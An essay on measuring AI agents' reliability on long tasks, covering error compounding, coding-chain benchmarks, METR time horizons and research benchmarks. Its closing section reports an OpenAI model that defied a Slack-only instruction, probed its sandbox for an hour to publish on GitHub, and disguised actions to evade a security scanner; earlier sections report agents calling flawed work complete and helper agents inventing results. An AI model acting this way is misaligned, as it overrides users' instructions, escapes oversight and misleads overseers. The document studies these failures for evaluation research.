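Like the audit calculation, the model assumes a constant rate and independent steps. It also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If an agent with 99% reliability per step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do any harm, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error. The task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success then rises from 69 steps to 693.

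Current agents often fail to notice their errors. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, with two to four hours allowed per step. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent said in its final report that the work was complete and named no shortcomings. In another 26%, the agent listed specific problems but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, but an agent that has misread the specification will write tests that repeat the mistake.

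The independence assumption also fails. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of its steps. If steps were independent and equally hard, it would complete at most 5.9% of tasks, since every task has at least five steps. It actually completed 18.5%, because successes came in clusters. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure.

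Broken code from the earlier step could explain that gap. But so could differences in model strength and task difficulty, which produce runs of passes or failures even when one step doesn't affect the next. Zeng and colleagues did not start later steps from correct code, so their results can't separate these explanations. They list that comparison as future work.

### Reading task-length data as a constant failure rate

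The same formula works with time in place of steps, so it can be applied to METR's time horizon, the task length (measured in skilled-human time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work. If it completes half of ten-hour tasks, it should complete 25% of twenty-hour tasks and 80% of tasks lasting 3.2 hours. For 99% success, tasks would have to be under nine minutes long. Under this assumption, the time horizon alone determines the agent's success rate at every task length. Sinha and colleagues show that the steady doubling of the time horizon in METR's data would then require only small and shrinking gains in accuracy per step.

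One reason to doubt this reading, from Peng and colleagues, is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. Two tasks that take a person ten hours can differ in how many stages they have, how much each stage depends on the last, and how easily the agent can check its work. Sinha and colleagues also found in their experiments that accuracy per step fell as a run went on, whereas their model assumes a constant rate.

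Even a perfect fit to the data wouldn't show that the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of a set of tasks have a 0.1% failure rate per step and half have a 2% rate, for an initial average of 1.05%. After 100 steps, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is only about 0.34%, though the rate within each task hasn't changed. If accumulated mistakes were also raising the rate within each task, the two effects could cancel, making the overall rate look constant.

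### The horizon residual

To find out whether an agent does worse on a long task than compounding predicts, Peng and colleagues propose testing it on each stage separately. Let $q_i$ be its chance of passing stage $i$ when it starts from a state in which the earlier stages are already correctly complete. Expected success on the whole task is the product of these stage rates. The *horizon residual* compares it with the success rate when the same agent works through the task from start to finish:

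$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad \Gamma_H = \log \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

The logarithm is natural. The stages can have different success rates, so the formula can allow for harder steps as well as the number of steps.

Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that must make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each 80% of the time when the repairs are tested separately. Its expected success on the whole task is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If it completes the whole task only 10% of the time, the residual is $\log(0.41/0.10) \approx 1.41$, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A tester who reported only the 10% would overstate the agent's problem with long tasks, since compounding alone would lower success to 41%.

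Estimating the residual takes many full runs. If the tester tried each repair 50 times and the whole task 50 times, a rough 95% interval for the residual would run from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the true shortfall could be a factor of anywhere from 1.7 to ten. Most of this uncertainty comes from the whole-task rate, which is based on only five successes.

A residual near zero means that the stage results predict the whole task well. A negative residual means that the agent does better than predicted. If it completed all four repairs 60% of the time, the residual would be about −0.38. The agent might do better because it becomes familiar with the code during the first repair, or because it goes back and fixes an early mistake that would have counted as a failure in the separate test.

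A positive residual does not identify a cause. Peng and colleagues show how to divide it among the stages, and in their example the largest share appears at the third repair. But the cause might be a careless edit during the first repair that did no damage until the third. Unlike in the full run, the agent starts each separate test with correct code and a short history, and it may also receive clearer instructions. To find out which of these differences matters, testers have to change one and hold the rest fixed, for example by clearing the conversation but leaving the agent's code alone.

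The choice of starting points can change the sign of the residual. Peng and colleagues recommend deciding on the stages and starting points before the full runs, trying several reasonable versions, and drawing a conclusion only if the sign stays the same across them. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and they found no existing study that carries out the whole procedure.

### What happens when agents inherit their own changes

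*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this comparison for bug fixing. It contains 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains, nearly all of which have three bugs. The bugs in each chain involve overlapping code. In one mode, the agent starts each bug from a codebase that already contains the correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In a second, it starts from the code it left behind, but in a new conversation. In a third, it keeps both its code and the conversation.

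Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from code with their own earlier changes, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context. The table shows the seven models' average results on the chains of three.

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes for earlier bugs | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
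| The agent's own earlier changes | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |

In the top row, agents that started from correct code did slightly better on later bugs, which is evidence against the explanation that later steps are harder. The difference between the rows must come from the inherited code.

Jin and colleagues examined the runs in which agents kept their full history within each bug, which included 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of these (48%), the same model fixed the bug when it started from correct code. This share may overstate the effect of earlier fixes, since an agent that fixes a bug only some of the time can succeed in one run and fail in another by chance. Where the researchers could trace the problem to a single shared file, the earlier fix had done too little about nine times as often as too much. For instance, an agent might change only the two files named in a bug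 report when the proper fix covered five, and a later bug would depend on the other three.

The drop in success on whole chains was much smaller. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they inherited their own changes. Taking 20.0% as the expected success rate gives a residual of only about 0.16. Jin and colleagues consider whole-chain success less informative because one missed bug fails the chain. But comparing the two measures suggests that agents whose earlier fixes had all passed did nearly as well on the next bug as they would have done from correct code, so most of the fall from 58.9% to 36.5% comes from agents that had already made a mistake.

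If a task counts as a success only when every part is right, compounding explains most of the decline in these short chains. But research projects usually continue after a mistake, and these agents did worst when continuing after one. The result also may not apply to typical bugs, because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model could fix more than half the bugs when starting from correct code. Chains of three are also too short to show damage that builds up slowly.

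*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences by dividing the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes that together deliver one piece of functionality. Agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from the project's official code. When they had to continue from their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

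These scores combine *recall*, the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass, with *precision*, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. The average milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,000 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones scores about 68% without completing the milestone, so the scores are not success rates. Under continuous development, the best agent fully completed only 13.37% of milestones. Putting 80% and 38% into the residual formula would therefore be a mistake.

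Separating precision from recall shows how the agents went wrong. They kept adding new functions at a fairly steady rate until the end of the sequence, but cumulative precision levelled off as they broke more and more of the old ones. A benchmark that resets the code after every task would record the steady additions but miss most of the accumulated breakage.

### Changing the errors in a model's history

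Neither coding study shows whether seeing its own past mistakes in the conversation also makes a model perform worse. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

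All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in the model's history with ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so a long context does some harm by itself. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors made them worse too. Because only the errors changed, this experiment can identify a cause, which the horizon residual can't. Sinha and colleagues call the effect *self-conditioning*.

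Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show self-conditioning. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to complete the task successfully instead of continuing the pattern in earlier answers, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns makes each turn more independent. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, but caution that the addition task lacks the many possible actions and sources of error in real agent work.

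The ChainSWE results suggest that, in coding, earlier mistakes harm later work mainly through the files rather than the conversation. Agents that kept their conversation from one bug to the next fixed 36.9% of bugs, and agents that started a new one fixed 36.5%. GPT-5.5 did better with its history, fixing 46.8% instead of 42.2%. Clearing a research agent's conversation might therefore do little good if its earlier mistakes remain in the code or data.

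### Whether the model or the harness supplies long-task ability

The harness controls how much of its history an agent sees and how it recovers when a tool fails, so a failure on a long task may be due to the harness as much as the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, argues that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete. But it also lists separating the effects of the model and the harness as an open measurement problem.

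SWE-Milestone provides some evidence that the model matters. Deng and colleagues ran three models in their developers' harnesses and in OpenHands, an independent one. Changing the harness moved each model's score by about two points, while the three models differed by up to 16 points within OpenHands. The results for fully completed milestones are less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more milestones than GPT-5.3-Codex when each used its developer's harness (11.57% to 9.58%), but fewer in OpenHands (8.46% to 12.50%). Each difference amounts to only a few milestones, so chance could explain both.

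In ChainSWE, the effect of the harness depended on the model. Jin and colleagues compared keeping the agent's full history, replacing the older part with a summary, and having helper agents read and edit files. When GPT-5.5 inherited its own changes, it fixed 49.0% of bugs with its full history, 42.4% with summaries and 35.2% with helpers. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed between 38.0% and 40.5% with all three.

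A harness can also lower performance on long tasks by making every step worse. With helpers, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 41.8% to 21.7% on its own code and from 61.8% to 36.2% on correct code, so most of the loss is unrelated to task length.

Comparing runs within a single harness can also mislead. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long programming tasks in which all 71 runs that compressed their history partway through failed, while 8.9% of the other runs succeeded. Compression may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have gone on long enough to need it.

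Researchers could separate the effects of the model and the harness by testing several models with each of several harnesses, both on whole tasks and on single stages that start from a correct state. Budgets would have to match, and the tasks should include both independent repairs and chains in which each change builds on the last, with stages of similar difficulty. Comparing the horizon residual across pairs would then show whether changing the model or the harness did more to close the gap between expected and observed success.

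Suppose a new harness raises the four-repair agent's success on the whole task from 10% to 35% but leaves success on each repair at 80%. The residual falls from 1.41 to about 0.16, so the harness has improved something specific to long tasks. If another harness raises success on each repair to 90% and on the whole task to 16%, expected success on the whole task rises to 66% and the residual is still about 1.41, so the agent has become better at individual repairs but not at combining them. A harness's effect may also differ from model to model, as it did in ChainSWE, in which case no single division between model and harness would hold for all agents.

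Cost is a limitation, but probably not a decisive one. Deng and colleagues put a full SWE-Milestone evaluation at roughly $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, running five models three times in each of four harnesses would cost about $30,000, plus the cost of the single-stage tests.

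## What clean, automatically scored tasks leave out of real research

In all the coding studies above, a program could check whether the agent had succeeded, but no such program exists for much of research. METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, is based mainly on tidy, self-contained tasks.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. One of the longer tasks, which takes eight hours, is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulator 30 times as fast. A program scores the result of every task.

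The researchers timed skilled people on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, they estimated it. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, counted every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each model has its own fitted $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

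Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These values give a $\beta$ of about 1 (with natural logarithms), so the odds of success are about $h/t$. A four-hour task is about four times as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds are about one to four, or about a 20% chance of success.

The same curve puts the model's 99% horizon at 36 seconds, but this is pure extrapolation. One of the paper's main authors says in a later note for METR that measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

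An average success rate of 50% can also be true of very few individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were which could rely on the agent for some two-hour jobs and never give it others.

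The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. Horizons also vary between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

The meaning of a very long time horizon is unclear for research projects, even in principle. The METR author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the job only if it required no feedback. The question had no right answer because the suite had no tasks with repeated human interaction.

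### Why the measurements have become unreliable

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails, but its current set has too few that the strongest models usually fail. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for that model.

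The human times are also least reliable for long tasks, because most of these have no timed human attempts. If METR's staff systematically misjudge how long such tasks take, they could be wrong about how much progress has sped up. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, dismissing the human sample as tiny and biased towards METR's peers. That is a fair criticism of any single model's horizon, but it applies less to the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Task lengths in the suite differ by a factor of about 10,000, and Kwa and colleagues found that random errors in the human times made little difference to the trend's slope.

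Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier models' horizons may have come from crossing this 2-to-30-minute range.

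METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Before the update, METR's plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

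The new tasks should help with the shortage of hard problems. But their lengths are estimates, so the doubts about how long people take on long tasks will likely remain.

### Messier tasks and unfamiliar code

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were cleaner than real work and tried to measure how much this mattered. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to be common in real work and hard for agents, including new situations, limited resources such as money or computing time, surroundings that change while the agent works, and the need to coordinate with others in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of these factors it has.

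Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point on the 16-point messiness scale lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extrapolating this trend to those scores would remove between half and nearly all of the expected success, but the study has no data in that range, so this is little more than a guess.

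Success rates rose at about the same pace on messy and clean tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between the start of 2023 and early 2025. If this pattern also holds for research, agents will reach a given level later on messy tasks than on clean ones, but improve at about the same rate. If messiness made time horizons ten times shorter, agents would need a little over three more doublings to reach the same level. That would take almost two years at seven months per doubling, or just over one year at four months.

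This is encouraging for anyone who wants to forecast from clean tests, but the evidence is limited. The "messy" half of the suite was still much tidier than real research, and the researchers designed the comparison to detect only large differences in trend.

Familiarity with the code made a large difference on real work at METR. On five issues that its staff needed to resolve in one of its own codebases, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Three models, GPT-4o, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, did about as well as their time horizons predicted when METR measured task length by the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it used the maintainers' times.

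A time horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take a capable newcomer. If the ratio from these five issues held more widely, a ten-hour horizon would correspond to between 33 minutes and two hours of a maintainer's work. A researcher who wants a better training recipe is like the maintainer because she already knows which scripts are obsolete and which past results to distrust. An agent that starts each session without notes lacks that knowledge every time, as a newcomer would.

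Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's own data contradict METR's chart by showing much shorter horizons on real research tasks. He also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. If he is right about the growth rate, the finding that messy and clean tasks improve at the same pace does not hold for research inside a laboratory. But a few months of data from one company can't establish that. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even if ability rose quickly.

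### What changes when people judge the work

Automatic scoring is one way tests are cleaner than real work. A test program can check whether a function returns the right value, but it can't easily check whether the documentation is clear or whether another engineer could maintain the code.

In 2025, METR compared the two kinds of scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each. METR's *Research Update* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's submissions and judged that none could go into the project without changes.

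Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original maintainers had taken to do a task from scratch.

The sample is too small to estimate how often passing submissions are usable. Even if half were usable, METR would have found none in a sample of four about 6% of the time. Both projects have unusually strict standards, the agent used a basic harness, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. The result does show that code can pass every test and still need substantial work.

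In a larger study with newer models, METR (March 2026) recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems reported by users. The maintainers reviewed 296 submissions by five models, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its submissions accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score with this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests.

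Some rejections were about style, but in others the maintainers found that the code did not fix the problem or broke something else. The tests made the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid fix, much less often. When maintainers reviewed submissions that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues, they found this mistake in only one issue.

The two studies treated missing tests differently, so the change from 0% to about 50% can't be read as progress. The 2025 study counted a submission as unusable if it lacked adequate tests of its own, which was enough to fail all four that had passed automatic scoring. In 2026, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because the agents had not been asked to write any.

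The study also differed from normal code review. The maintainers reviewed old issues without their usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human fixes. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions or feedback could remove many of the problems and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

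The study is less informative about the trend. Automatic scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference was only weakly significant. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the field at release. It is therefore unclear whether agents are improving more slowly at what people look for than at passing tests.

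One reason to expect such a difference is that developers can train a model on any automatically scored task by rewarding it for high scores. As the METR author points out, this makes it difficult to build an automatically scored test that does not overestimate real performance, since the test would have to be more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks.

### Tests built from research projects

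Maintainers know what a good bug fix looks like, but researchers may not know whether an idea is good until months after they start. Several groups have built tests from research work, and these tests differ mainly in how much of the project the groups decide for the agent beforehand.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives agents the code from published papers with each paper's new method removed, and the agents have to invent their own. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AARRI-Bench, a set of small tasks written by researchers to resemble those they would give an intern. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents that spent hours improving working programs on 36 tasks from the AutoLab collection. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces *shadow evaluations*,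 in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result.

| Test | What is realistic | What is fixed in advance | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | Real research code; the agent must find a method | Goal, data, measure of success, methods to beat | The papers' own scoring scripts |
| AARRI-Bench | Everyday situations from researchers' own work | Instructions, files, reference solution | Test scripts |
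| AutoLab tasks | Repeated experiments over 2 to 12 hours | Goal, working starting program, time limit | An automatic scorer |
| Shadow evaluations | An open question, six days, internet access | Question, format of the paper, budget | The original authors |

#### Finding a new method

ResearchGym contains five papers from 2025, which Garikaparthi and colleagues chose from 1,387 candidates. They kept only papers with public code, modest computing needs and results that a program could score. These criteria make the test cheap to run and the scoring objective, but they exclude projects in which deciding what to measure is part of the research.

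The main agent, which used GPT-5, had three attempts at each paper. It beat the methods supplied with the code in only one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the human researchers' published method. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also did well occasionally but not reliably.

The agent tended to be impatient, managed its time badly, was overconfident in weak ideas, and struggled to coordinate parallel experiments. These problems would matter more in the training-recipe project, which has no scoring script.

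#### Behaving like a research intern

The 82 tasks in AARRI-Bench are much smaller. Some test practical skills such as setting up an experiment, and others test whether the agent notices a dead end, disagrees with a bad instruction or works out what a paper really contributed. Claude Opus 4.7 with a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent did best of the 16 combinations of model and harness, completing 68.3% of the tasks.

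The 68.3% figure can't be read as the share of an intern's work the agent could do, because Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents. The benchmark therefore probably makes agents look worse than a random sample of intern work would. Scoring by test script also works against the benchmark's aim, because the tasks are about judgment, and whoever writes the script has to decide in advance what good judgment would produce.

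#### Improving a working program

The AutoLab tasks are closer to the test version of the training-recipe project. The agent receives a correct but slow or inaccurate program and has to improve it, and it gets a score after each attempt. Li and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task, which cost about $100,000. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739 out of 1, where a higher score means a larger improvement.

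The study separates three parts of the work: choosing a promising direction, turning it into working code, and responding to results. All seven models were good at writing working code, scoring between 0.880 and 0.967. They were worse at finding strong directions early, scoring between 0.473 and 0.612. On model-development tasks, agents almost always produced code that ran, but they had more trouble keeping their gains and recovering from changes that made results worse.

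Li and colleagues then took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and used language models to judge whether the method was new. The language models judged only three to be new. The team describes current agents as "engineering optimizers" more than autonomous researchers. That description fits the evidence, but AutoLab rewards better scores, not new ideas. An engineer who could meet a goal with a known technique would have little reason to invent one.

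#### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues used no automatic score. They worked with the researchers who wrote two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so neither agent could have found the answers online or learned them in training. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

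Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for GPUs and full use of a computer. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Afterwards they reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped only with matters such as passwords and a fault in the harness. Before the results were known, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

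The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the data-detection paper a 1, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow.

Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the original authors had first tried, but the logs show where the projects went wrong. The personas agent had set aside about 42 hours to explore different ideas but settled on one after five. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that nothing would work. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

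The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the criticism did not lead them to redesign their experiments. Over about 15 rounds, the harness's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviews contained many of the same objections as the human ones, but the serious objections were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

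The agents were honest about their failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and both agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had got nowhere, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

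Human judgment of research is unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. But the agents' papers were not borderline. Both were over the page limit, and NeurIPS could have rejected them for that alone, without review.

Even this test leaves out much of a real project. Someone else had already found a question worth asking, it stayed the same all week, and the agents did not have to work with a laboratory's existing code. Since the agents failed under these easier conditions, the omissions do not weaken the negative result, but they would matter a lot if a future agent passed.

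### How tests can understate ability

Most of the differences so far make agents look better in tests than they would at work. But an agent can also fail a test because the tester gave it poor tools, too little money or nobody to ask.

Kwa and colleagues call their horizons a reasonable lower bound. They spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting the harness for each of two models and made only minor changes for the others. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so the testers could have spent far more on each attempt and still paid less than the expert's fee.

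One way to spend more is to run the agent several times and keep the best result. In the AutoLab study, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on average scores but only 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted the best of three runs. Keeping the best result works well when a program can identify it. In open-ended research, someone has to read all three papers to choose the best, and AI reviewers may not be able to do that. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations gave poor papers negative reviews, but there were no good papers to test whether they would recognise one.

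A larger budget helps an agent only if the agent uses it well. Both main agents in the shadow evaluations left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own harness. That agent instead spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for a proper experiment or for writing the paper.

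The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also tested what agents achieve with more money, using a task based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of work, though it regards the figure as very uncertain. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while apparent gains by two older models turned out to be noise. Agents were better value than people only for small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best model.

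The effect of the harness is harder to determine. In AARRI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% with Claude Code, 64.6% with Hermes Agent and 68.3% with Mini-SWE-Agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple harnesses may distract strong models less. But the highest and lowest scores differ by about five tasks out of 82, and another model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, did best with Hermes Agent. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code gave more consistent results in their own developers' harnesses, but their best scores hardly changed.

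A better harness might still have helped in the shadow evaluations. A fault in OpenClaw, the harness Kirgis and colleagues used, forced them to reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and the agents lost some of what they had learned. However, the agent with more resets did not do noticeably worse in other respects, and the run in Codex had many of the same problems. More reasoning did help, since in trial runs without it the agents skimmed the literature and wrote even less readable papers.

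The lack of a colleague to give feedback may be the handicap that matters most for research. A maintainer who rejects a submission normally says why, and the 26 minutes of repairs in METR's 2025 study might have taken only a comment or two if the agent could have made them itself. Agents inside AI companies get this kind of help, and OpenAI's figures include such human interventions. A test without it measures how well an agent works alone, which is less than what a researcher and an agent can do together.

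It is less certain that help would have rescued the two research projects. The agents already had plenty of criticism and used it badly. They lacked someone to tell them which of the 20 objections was fatal, which an experienced researcher might have done in five minutes. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by repeating a shadow evaluation and letting the agent ask the paper's authors one question a day. If the agent's paper improved a great deal, the original result would reflect the effect of working alone more than research ability.

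Newer models may also do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They plan further runs with newer systems.

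## How unwanted behaviour emerges over long runs

The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up too early. OpenAI has had the opposite problem with an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. But during limited internal use, the model did things that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards and restored limited use.

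### The NanoGPT incident

One failure happened in an internal OpenAI evaluation that used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The contest's own instructions ask entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model tried to follow those instead. Its sandbox, the isolated environment in which its commands run, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its submission.

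Earlier models had found no way out and given up on the GitHub submission. They would have passed a test that checked only whether anything reached GitHub, though they may have been no more inclined to follow the user's instruction.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI could not delete everything afterwards, as a tester can in an ordinary test, because the result was already in other people's work.

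### Repeated attempts at a blocked goal

The NanoGPT case shows persistence most clearly. OpenAI's previous models usually stopped at a sandbox restriction and returned to the user, while the new one often kept trying. As with the clean audits, a small risk adds up over many attempts. An agent with a 1% chance of getting past a restriction on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

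In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem but that their solutions were private. It tried to get the solutions from the evaluation's servers, but an automatic scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised its actions to avoid triggering the scanner. It disclosed this to the user in its reasoning and comments.

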